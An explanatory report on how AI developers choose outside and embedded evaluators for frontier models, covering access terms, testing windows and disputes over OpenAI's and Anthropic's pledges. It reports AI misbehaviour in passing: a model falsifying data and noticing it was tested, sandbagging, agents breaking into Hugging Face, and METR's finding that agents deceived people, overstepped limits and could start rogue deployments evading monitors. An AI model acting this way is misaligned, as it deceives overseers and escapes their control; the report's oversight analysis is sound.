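# How AI developers choose the outside evaluators who test their frontier models

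## What external evaluators do and how a developer chooses them

An external evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices. Frontier developers are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Before releasing a model, they usually test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users. Often they also let outsiders run their own tests before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. These outsiders include nonprofits such as METR, which measures how well models work without human help, security companies such as Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

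Developers mostly choose their outside evaluators themselves. Companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). A company that volunteers for an assessment can also choose the evaluator and set the terms. People disagree about whether developers should have this control. Some would leave the choice with developers, some would limit it to evaluators who meet outside standards, some would have a separate body assign the evaluator, and some would open testing to any qualified researcher who applies.

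### What an evaluator receives and what it returns

Developers usually give an evaluator an account on their application programming interface (API), through which the evaluator's software sends the model questions or tasks and records the answers. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access, because the evaluator sees only what goes in and what comes out. The usefulness of this access depends heavily on what the developer allows. Public versions of a model refuse dangerous requests, partly because of their training and partly because separate filters block them, so when a model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it could. To find out, the evaluator needs the developer to turn off the filters or provide a helpful-only model, which is a version trained to answer harmful requests too. The developer can also show the evaluator the model's chain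 of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that some cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, might be visible only there.

Evaluators less often get deeper access. With grey-box access, an evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or retrain the model on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, it can inspect and alter the model's internal states. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict outsiders to black-box access. They concede that the companies have a reason, because a skilled analyst can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities alone, but argue that evaluators can work through an API or on the developer's premises, so that the model's parameters never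 leave the company's servers.

An evaluator also needs information about the model it is testing. Useful documents describe the training data, the company's deployment plans, the results of its internal tests and the design of its safeguards. Sometimes the company provides only an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, without sharing those results. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access to systems, staff and documents, can see far more.

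Evaluators usually give the developer a set of measurements and an interpretation of them. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's newest flagship model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, placed Astra in a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data. It did so 17 times in 10,000 runs, compared with 36 in 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report OpenAI published with the model. Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was probably in a test and the evaluators had had little time.

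### Three forms of outside assessment at OpenAI

OpenAI divides its work with outside evaluators into three forms, which give the evaluators very different amounts of control. In one form, independent evaluation, an outside team tests an early copy of the model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a capability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, these evaluations included tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

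In a methodology review, the outsiders examine tests that OpenAI has run. The company used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters it planned to publish, which would let anyone retrain it for harmful ends. OpenAI retrained the model itself to estimate the worst case, and over several weeks showed reviewers its methods and the records of its test runs. It adopted some of their recommendations, changed the final retraining procedure, and explained why it rejected the others. OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment and skill for experiments on that scale. That is a fair reason, but while reviewers can find gaps in the developer's evidence, they are unlikely to discover surprising results that its own experiments missed.

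Expert probing is the third form, in which the developer frames the question and draws the conclusion. OpenAI gave a panel of biologists a helpful-only model and asked them to try scenarios they had devised themselves, then score how much the model would help an expert like them and how much it would help a novice. The biologists answered in structured surveys, which OpenAI used as one input to its own assessment.

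### One engagement from invitation to system card

Following a single engagement helps show where the developer makes decisions. OpenAI is the best case because it has published excerpts from its contracts.

A developer first decides whether to invite outside evaluators and, if so, which ones. Safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle severe risks, give little guidance. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the signatories undertook to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI undertakes to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Neither phrase specifies when an outside test is necessary or how a company should choose between two competent candidates. OpenAI's account of its external testing describes the organisations as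 "qualified" and having "deep expertise", but doesn't explain what qualifies them. Google similarly said it had selected the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024 for their expertise in fields such as cyber security and chemical and biological risk. The closest thing to a further criterion is in the Astra system card, where OpenAI writes that its work with four firms that tried to break the model's safeguards builds on "longstanding relationships", since testers who return for several launches come to know its policies and refine their attacks. This makes sense as engineering, but it also gives firms that have tested before an advantage over those that have not.

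An evaluator who accepts the invitation signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's standard excerpts treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. The company offers every evaluator compensation, either money or free use of its models, and some decline it.

The evaluator has more say over the scope of testing. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI describes choosing subjects where the potential harm is greatest and where a government has expertise that others lack. It also says that the freedom to choose which risks to test helps give an outside evaluator legitimacy. But the developer still decides which versions of the model to hand over and what to reveal about them, and this affects the conclusions. For example, Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison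 when it measured how often Astra remarked on being in a test.

The developer then sets the start and end of the evaluators' access, because it decides when a copy is ready to share and when the finished model goes on sale.

Evaluators mostly decide for themselves how to run their tests, but within limits that can be tight. UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitoring would catch Astra when the model acts over many steps, and it found that up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated hacking runs. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards after the evaluators have tested them. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said that it had fixed a problem in the safeguards against misuse for hacking and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. UK AISI was unable to check the final configuration, and Transformer's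 *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), a critical article in a newsletter on AI policy, concluded that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

The developer also decides what evaluators can publish about an unreleased model and what the system card will contain. OpenAI reviews and approves these publications, which it describes as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. It shows evaluators the system card summaries in advance, but it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it has "the final say" on the content. The developer has less control once the model is on sale, because anyone can then test the public version and publish the results. Those tests are run with the filters on and without the special copies.

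### How long evaluators have had

Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators' access before release as ranging from none, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The 20-business-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least that long as appropriate for most evaluations. Actual windows have usually been shorter. The fullest list is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked, so individual entries may contain errors.

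The longest documented window on that list for a recent model was for GPT-5. METR received a first copy on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August, and worked on it for three weeks. If METR kept access until release day, which is unclear, it had 20 working days, which only just reaches the European figure. METR had about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year, and seven days for GPT-4.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, CAISI had one week and UK AISI had three working days. Apollo Research had three days for Astra, two of them with the chain of thought visible.

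Three working days are enough to run automated tests and little else, judging by estimates UK AISI wrote before February 2025. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Manual searches for weaknesses take one to two weeks, and the deepest studies, with full teams of experts, can take several weeks. Evaluators now arrive with test suites they have used on earlier models, so a short visit probably yields more than it did then, but not when a new model calls for new experiments. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

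Longer windows occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release. A model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators describe a version the company never sells. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but think that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems.

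### Who has tested which models

Outside testing before release was rare until recently. In the first half of 2023 METR, then part of another organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but it could not retrain GPT-4 and did not see the version that OpenAI released. A year later the leading laboratories still rarely used outside evaluators, and Google DeepMind accounted for almost all the recent public cases. METR's list of its reports shows the change since then. It has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, and 11 since then that METR marks as partnerships with the developer, the most recent on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A partnership does not always mean a test before release. The GPT-4o report came out in August 2024, when the model had been on sale since May. All 11 reports concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR's three reports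 without company involvement concern the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Disclosure is similarly uneven. The best view across companies comes from a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It asked developers whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test a recent model for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI answered yes for its o3 model, named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), and listed the subjects each had covered. It said the longest testing window was more than two weeks. xAI said it had commissioned no such tests. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, ticked yes but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to identify. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no answers.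 The answers are the companies' own statements, and nobody outside has audited them.

The most complete records for 2026 are those for OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) on 24 July. thezvi's commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, quotes from UK AISI's hacking tests, in which the model was modestly weaker than Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table compares these releases with older disclosures from other developers, whose practices may have changed since. For example, METR now counts xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of models.

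| Developer and model | Named evaluators and what they tested | Unnamed evaluators and other gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | UK AISI: attacks beyond the permitted scope, sabotage of safety research, abilities that could defeat monitoring. Apollo Research: deception and sabotage. SecureBio: biology. Irregular: hacking. Gray Swan: prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | Four private firms that tried to break the safeguards |
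| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6, 5 and 5.5 (February to September 2026) | UK AISI: hacking (Opus 5). METR: autonomous capabilities (Opus 5.5). UK AISI and CAISI also tested Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | None | All of them: groups from universities, civil society and business |
| xAI: model in the 2025 survey | None | None: xAI commissioned no outside tests before release |
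| Zhipu AI: model in the 2025 survey | None | All of them, at the company's preference |

The same few evaluators appear repeatedly. UK AISI, Apollo Research and Irregular all tested o3 in 2025, and all three appear again in OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra in September. Readers can look up who funds these organisations and what else they have published, but they can't do this for four firms in the Astra card because it doesn't name them. OpenAI still relies on those firms for the reassuring result that none of them found a jailbreak (a way round the safeguards) that met its criteria for severity.

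## The first embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Tests through an API can't show how a developer's own staff use a model, what the model did during training, or whether anyone reads the alerts when it misbehaves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few evaluators into their offices to examine these things. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those inspectors have a statutory right to enter, whereas an AI company invites its embedded evaluators and negotiates what each of them may see. The choice of evaluator therefore matters at least as much as it does in pre-deployment testing.

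### METR's pilot and the September pledges

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. A staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of its internal monitoring systems, the software that watches the AI agents Anthropic uses for its own work and flags harmful behaviour. The exercise revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Tests of a finished model through an API would probably have missed them, because the monitors run only on Anthropic's own systems. One person examined only part of one safeguard, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues treat the exercise as a demonstration that such work is feasible. A second visit followed in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

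The Hugging Face break-in became the main argument for letting evaluators work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo also cites models' awareness of being tested, which had already made its own results on Astra hard to interpret.

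On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, so that outsiders could verify that a company follows its stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that his company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment. Nadella cautioned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

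How much access Altman and Amodei had promised depends on which employees the evaluators are compared with. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think the right comparison is with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. They think the developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to the evaluator. METR wrote in October, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees.

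On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. Security researchers commonly do the same for software companies, because publishing a weakness before it is fixed helps attackers. In an embedded assessment, it also means the developer hears of every finding first.

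### Anthropic chooses Accenture, then admits METR

Anthropic made its first choice under the pledge on 18 September, six days after the essay, when it picked the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), alignment assessments and tests of the safeguards. Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments deploy AI and so understands how they use it in practice, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. That experience is a reasonable qualification for judging how a model will behave in an office, but it is less relevant to judging whether a model in training is learning to deceive its developers.

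Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. ITPro describes the money as expanding capacity in the field. It is not a fee for examining Anthropic, but Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the task and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture intends to do similar work for other AI developers. Anthropic said in September that the exact details were "still being worked out".

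Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around its Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture would also give tens of thousands of its developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment ever. The companies planned joint products for chief information officers and for regulated industries such as banking and health care, and agreed to invest together in a Claude centre inside Accenture.

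Accenture therefore earns money by bringing Claude into other companies, and a damaging finding about Claude could cost it sales. This concern is inferred from the commercial arrangement, not from anything Faculty has done, and Faculty may report such a finding anyway. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers objected to this kind of tie in a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers.

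Anthropic was meanwhile talking to METR about METR taking on parts of the embedded evaluation with its own funding. METR says it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Unlike the objection to Accenture, this one concerns personal and philanthropic connections, which an evaluator can have without receiving a fee.

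By the middle of October METR had a team of six with employee-level access at Anthropic, judging by comments that Global Security Mag collected from computer security professionals. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, welcomed the arrangement and said companies rarely give an independent party this much access voluntarily. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs considered it better than nothing but thought that six people could not audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expected the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so that some things would go unread. Krell was commenting from outside and did not know how METR divides its work, but broader access does give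 evaluators more to read, which takes more people.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 29 September, after the pledges but before OpenAI's own agreements, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press and Forbes reports from that week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". That wording doesn't specify a level of access, so a company could satisfy it with a much narrower assessment than Altman had promised.

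OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators with quite different tasks: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promises to give them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

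Apollo Research has the broadest question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of its successors. In two stages, the team is to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. To assess training, Apollo is to receive code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. The material includes the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch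 report. Apollo can also query versions of the model saved partway through training.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The two have also agreed in principle on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

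Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will assess whether OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task as intended) are good enough. OpenAI relies on these tests when it argues that a model is safe. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's own announcement, gives the fullest account of terms from any of the four. It describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. The two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI expects to last about eight weeks.

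Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He takes the refusal as evidence of good motives, but OpenAI's reported interest could also be seen as putting Goodfire in an unusual position as its evaluator.

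The table lists the terms of all six arrangements. In every case the developer decided which evaluator to admit. A dash marks a term that none of the accounts cited here describes.

| Developer and the evaluator it chose | Team and duration | What the evaluator can see | Who picks the staff it interviews | Who pays | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Accenture's Faculty (September) | Team: –. Investment planned over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's"; details unsettled in September | –, though evaluators may speak directly to employees | Anthropic, directly; Accenture also invests | – |
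| Anthropic: METR (October) | Six people; duration: – | Employee-level access | – | METR, under the plan discussed in September | – |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research (November) | Six people, four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records | OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | – | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
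| OpenAI: METR (November) | – | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records for one training run | – | –, but METR says it takes no money from AI companies | – |
| OpenAI: Transluce (November) | Team: –. Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI, which approves researchers in advance | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
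| OpenAI: Goodfire (November) | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | – | – | Goodfire will publish findings as the work proceeds; other terms: – |

### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts how it can publish information from conversations. If an engineer says that colleagues ignored a warning during a training run, for example, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It must confirm the claim independently, such as from the logs, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but it also means that revealing remarks about events that left no record reach the public only if OpenAI agrees.

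OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo is allowed to say how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers OpenAI's agreement to them essential to the pilot. These rights let readers learn that OpenAI asked Apollo to leave out evidence, though readers still can't check a finding without that evidence.

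Transluce has editorial control over its report, with similar terms on redaction. It intends to publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish any results about it, a restriction that goes further than Apollo's published terms. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is to receive the complete, unredacted findings, including those about the internal model. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

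### How the terms compare with employee-like access

Some restrictions in the OpenAI agreements need not count as breaches of the promise, because they fall within the recommendations of Charnock, Williams and colleagues. The researchers accept that evaluators working on site may come across trade secrets by accident, and suggest vetting the evaluators' staff, supervising their activity, limiting what they take away and imposing cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere. OpenAI's protocols include a secure workspace and cooling-off periods. Its right to approve Transluce's staff, on grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, is a form of vetting.

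The publication terms also come close to what Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose. They would give the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator say when a redaction is material. Apollo and Transluce have roughly these terms, apart from the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce's route to the board committee resembles the escalation procedure in the same proposal.

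The agreements fall furthest short on time, scope and people. The authors want embedded assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and accept periodic reviews of flexible length only as an interim measure. OpenAI has agreed to four months with Apollo and six weeks with Transluce. An employee doing risk assessments could follow a problem from one model or team to another, but Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and it may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring in the company before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR report reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This probably matters most for complaints, because an employee is unlikely to raise a worry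 about safety practices with an evaluator who must first tell the employer.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had asked for employee-equivalent access in September and described the November pilot as a step towards broader rights. It accepted the narrower terms presumably because limited access to OpenAI was better than none, and OpenAI had made no binding commitment to offer more.

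Anthropic's arrangements match the promise better on paper, since the descriptions of Faculty's and METR's access both liken it to an employee's. But the accounts cited here give far less detail about the terms of those arrangements. The longer list of restrictions at OpenAI partly reflects how much Apollo and Transluce chose to disclose, and it does not establish that Faculty or METR can see more at Anthropic than Apollo can at OpenAI.

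### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that many AI researchers saw no sign of the access Altman had promised. It objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and can set different terms for each of them. It also noted that OpenAI tends to call the assessments "collaborations". The magazine disclosed in the article that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the article's factual claims about staff approval and scope agree with what Transluce and Apollo have published.

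Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She stressed that none of the four can read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Slack messages record what colleagues said to each other before any evaluator asked, whereas employees choose what to say in an interview.

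Mowshowitz was more favourable. He called the four organisations good picks and was glad the work was happening when nobody had forced OpenAI to do it. But he thought it fell well short of Altman's commitment. He argued that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considered the main function of an embedded evaluator. Amodei had given that function as the reason for having embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the agreements satisfy the White House Accord, and thought it telling that OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin, another critic he quotes, said the scope of METR's work was extremely narrow but the collaborations were a reasonable first step.

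The harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. They said the structure made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted, and they saw the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already committed to continued, employee-like access. The three are in a dispute with OpenAI and have reason to be critical, but they also know better than most outsiders what an ordinary researcher there can see.

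Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, told NPR that the company was giving evaluators in the pilots deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing its safety claims. OpenAI did not claim that this matched an employee's access. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said that evaluators may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

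Raila's point about standards is partly right, because the arrangements are new and the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that sets conditions for outside evaluations, had only recently outlined minimum terms for embedded work. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms differ from a level of access that Altman himself had named. OpenAI's better defence, which it gives less often, is that these are pilots and later ones will be broader. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, will give an early indication of whether they are.

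### The December dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo's disagreement with OpenAI became public in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that this access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

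Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which follows TechCrunch's reporting. Chen said the evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still negotiating.

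The two statements could both be literally true, because the largest reinforcement learning run involves a great deal of material but is one stage in the training of one model. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough for Apollo's four claims. Records from one run provide direct evidence about whether training rewarded subversion. They provide little evidence about whether models attempted subversion later, while staff were using them, and none about models that the run didn't produce. Chen described the access as initial, which suggests that more may follow for the second stage. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell what access OpenAI would deny. OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement it considers inaccurate.

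Apollo may eventually answer this in the reports it has the right to publish, which are to cover the questions it could not assess as well as the ones it could. It has not announced a date for them. Transluce's six weeks began in early December and should end around mid-January 2027.

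## The case for letting developers choose

Developers seldom argue outright that they should choose their own evaluators, but their explanations of the conditions they set for outsiders amount to a case for it. The most developed versions come from OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that publishes papers on safety practice.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to a company's own safety work, not a replacement for it, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. Developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessment should go, based on what they expect to yield meaningful results given the model, the risk and the evaluator's qualifications. OpenAI has the same freedom under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California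 and the European Union. The framework states that the company "may solicit" input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, and sets no rule about who they should be.

Anthropic has said less about the principle, but supporters of developer choice can cite its pledge on embedded evaluators as an example of a company offering outsiders access that no law requires.

Developers should clearly control some kinds of outside help. A company may hire biologists to design a test that its staff could not, or bring in extra people during busy periods of testing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this supplementation. It would be odd for a public body to pick a company's consultants. The dispute is about outsiders who check the developer's tests and reasoning, or who examine its safety claims with their own methods. Who chooses them is disputed because they may find that the developer is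 wrong.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best evidence for voluntary arrangements is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought, and unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR used information about the models' architecture to establish that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the models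 to make their reasoning look legible. These facts matter because monitoring software reads the written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model that could reason at length in private might evade it. The companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

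The four companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, but they could not veto these conclusions. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval. METR also says that its broad, deep access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that its previous projects had needed.

The companies still kept a good deal of control. Any company could leave the project unannounced until it approved the use of its unpublished information, so readers can't know whether a fifth one joined and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this removed some interesting supporting details. It also says that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement, including about which redactions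 to contest.

The project shows that four competitors will let the same outsider examine their internal AI systems and publish a worrying conclusion. It is weaker evidence that developers need to choose the evaluator. METR designed the process, and the companies mainly chose whether to take part. An independent body could also arrange for a single evaluator to put similar questions to all four. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and a second round with the same four companies would be better evidence that voluntary access lasts.

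### Protecting unreleased models and trade secrets

Developers most often cite security as their reason for restricting outsiders. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe what a developer has reason to protect. The model's parameters cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who steals them has the model. Details of its architecture and training are valuable to competitors because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given performance. One estimate they cite is that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them.

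Giving more people access creates more ways for these things to leak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, lists seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login credentials, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

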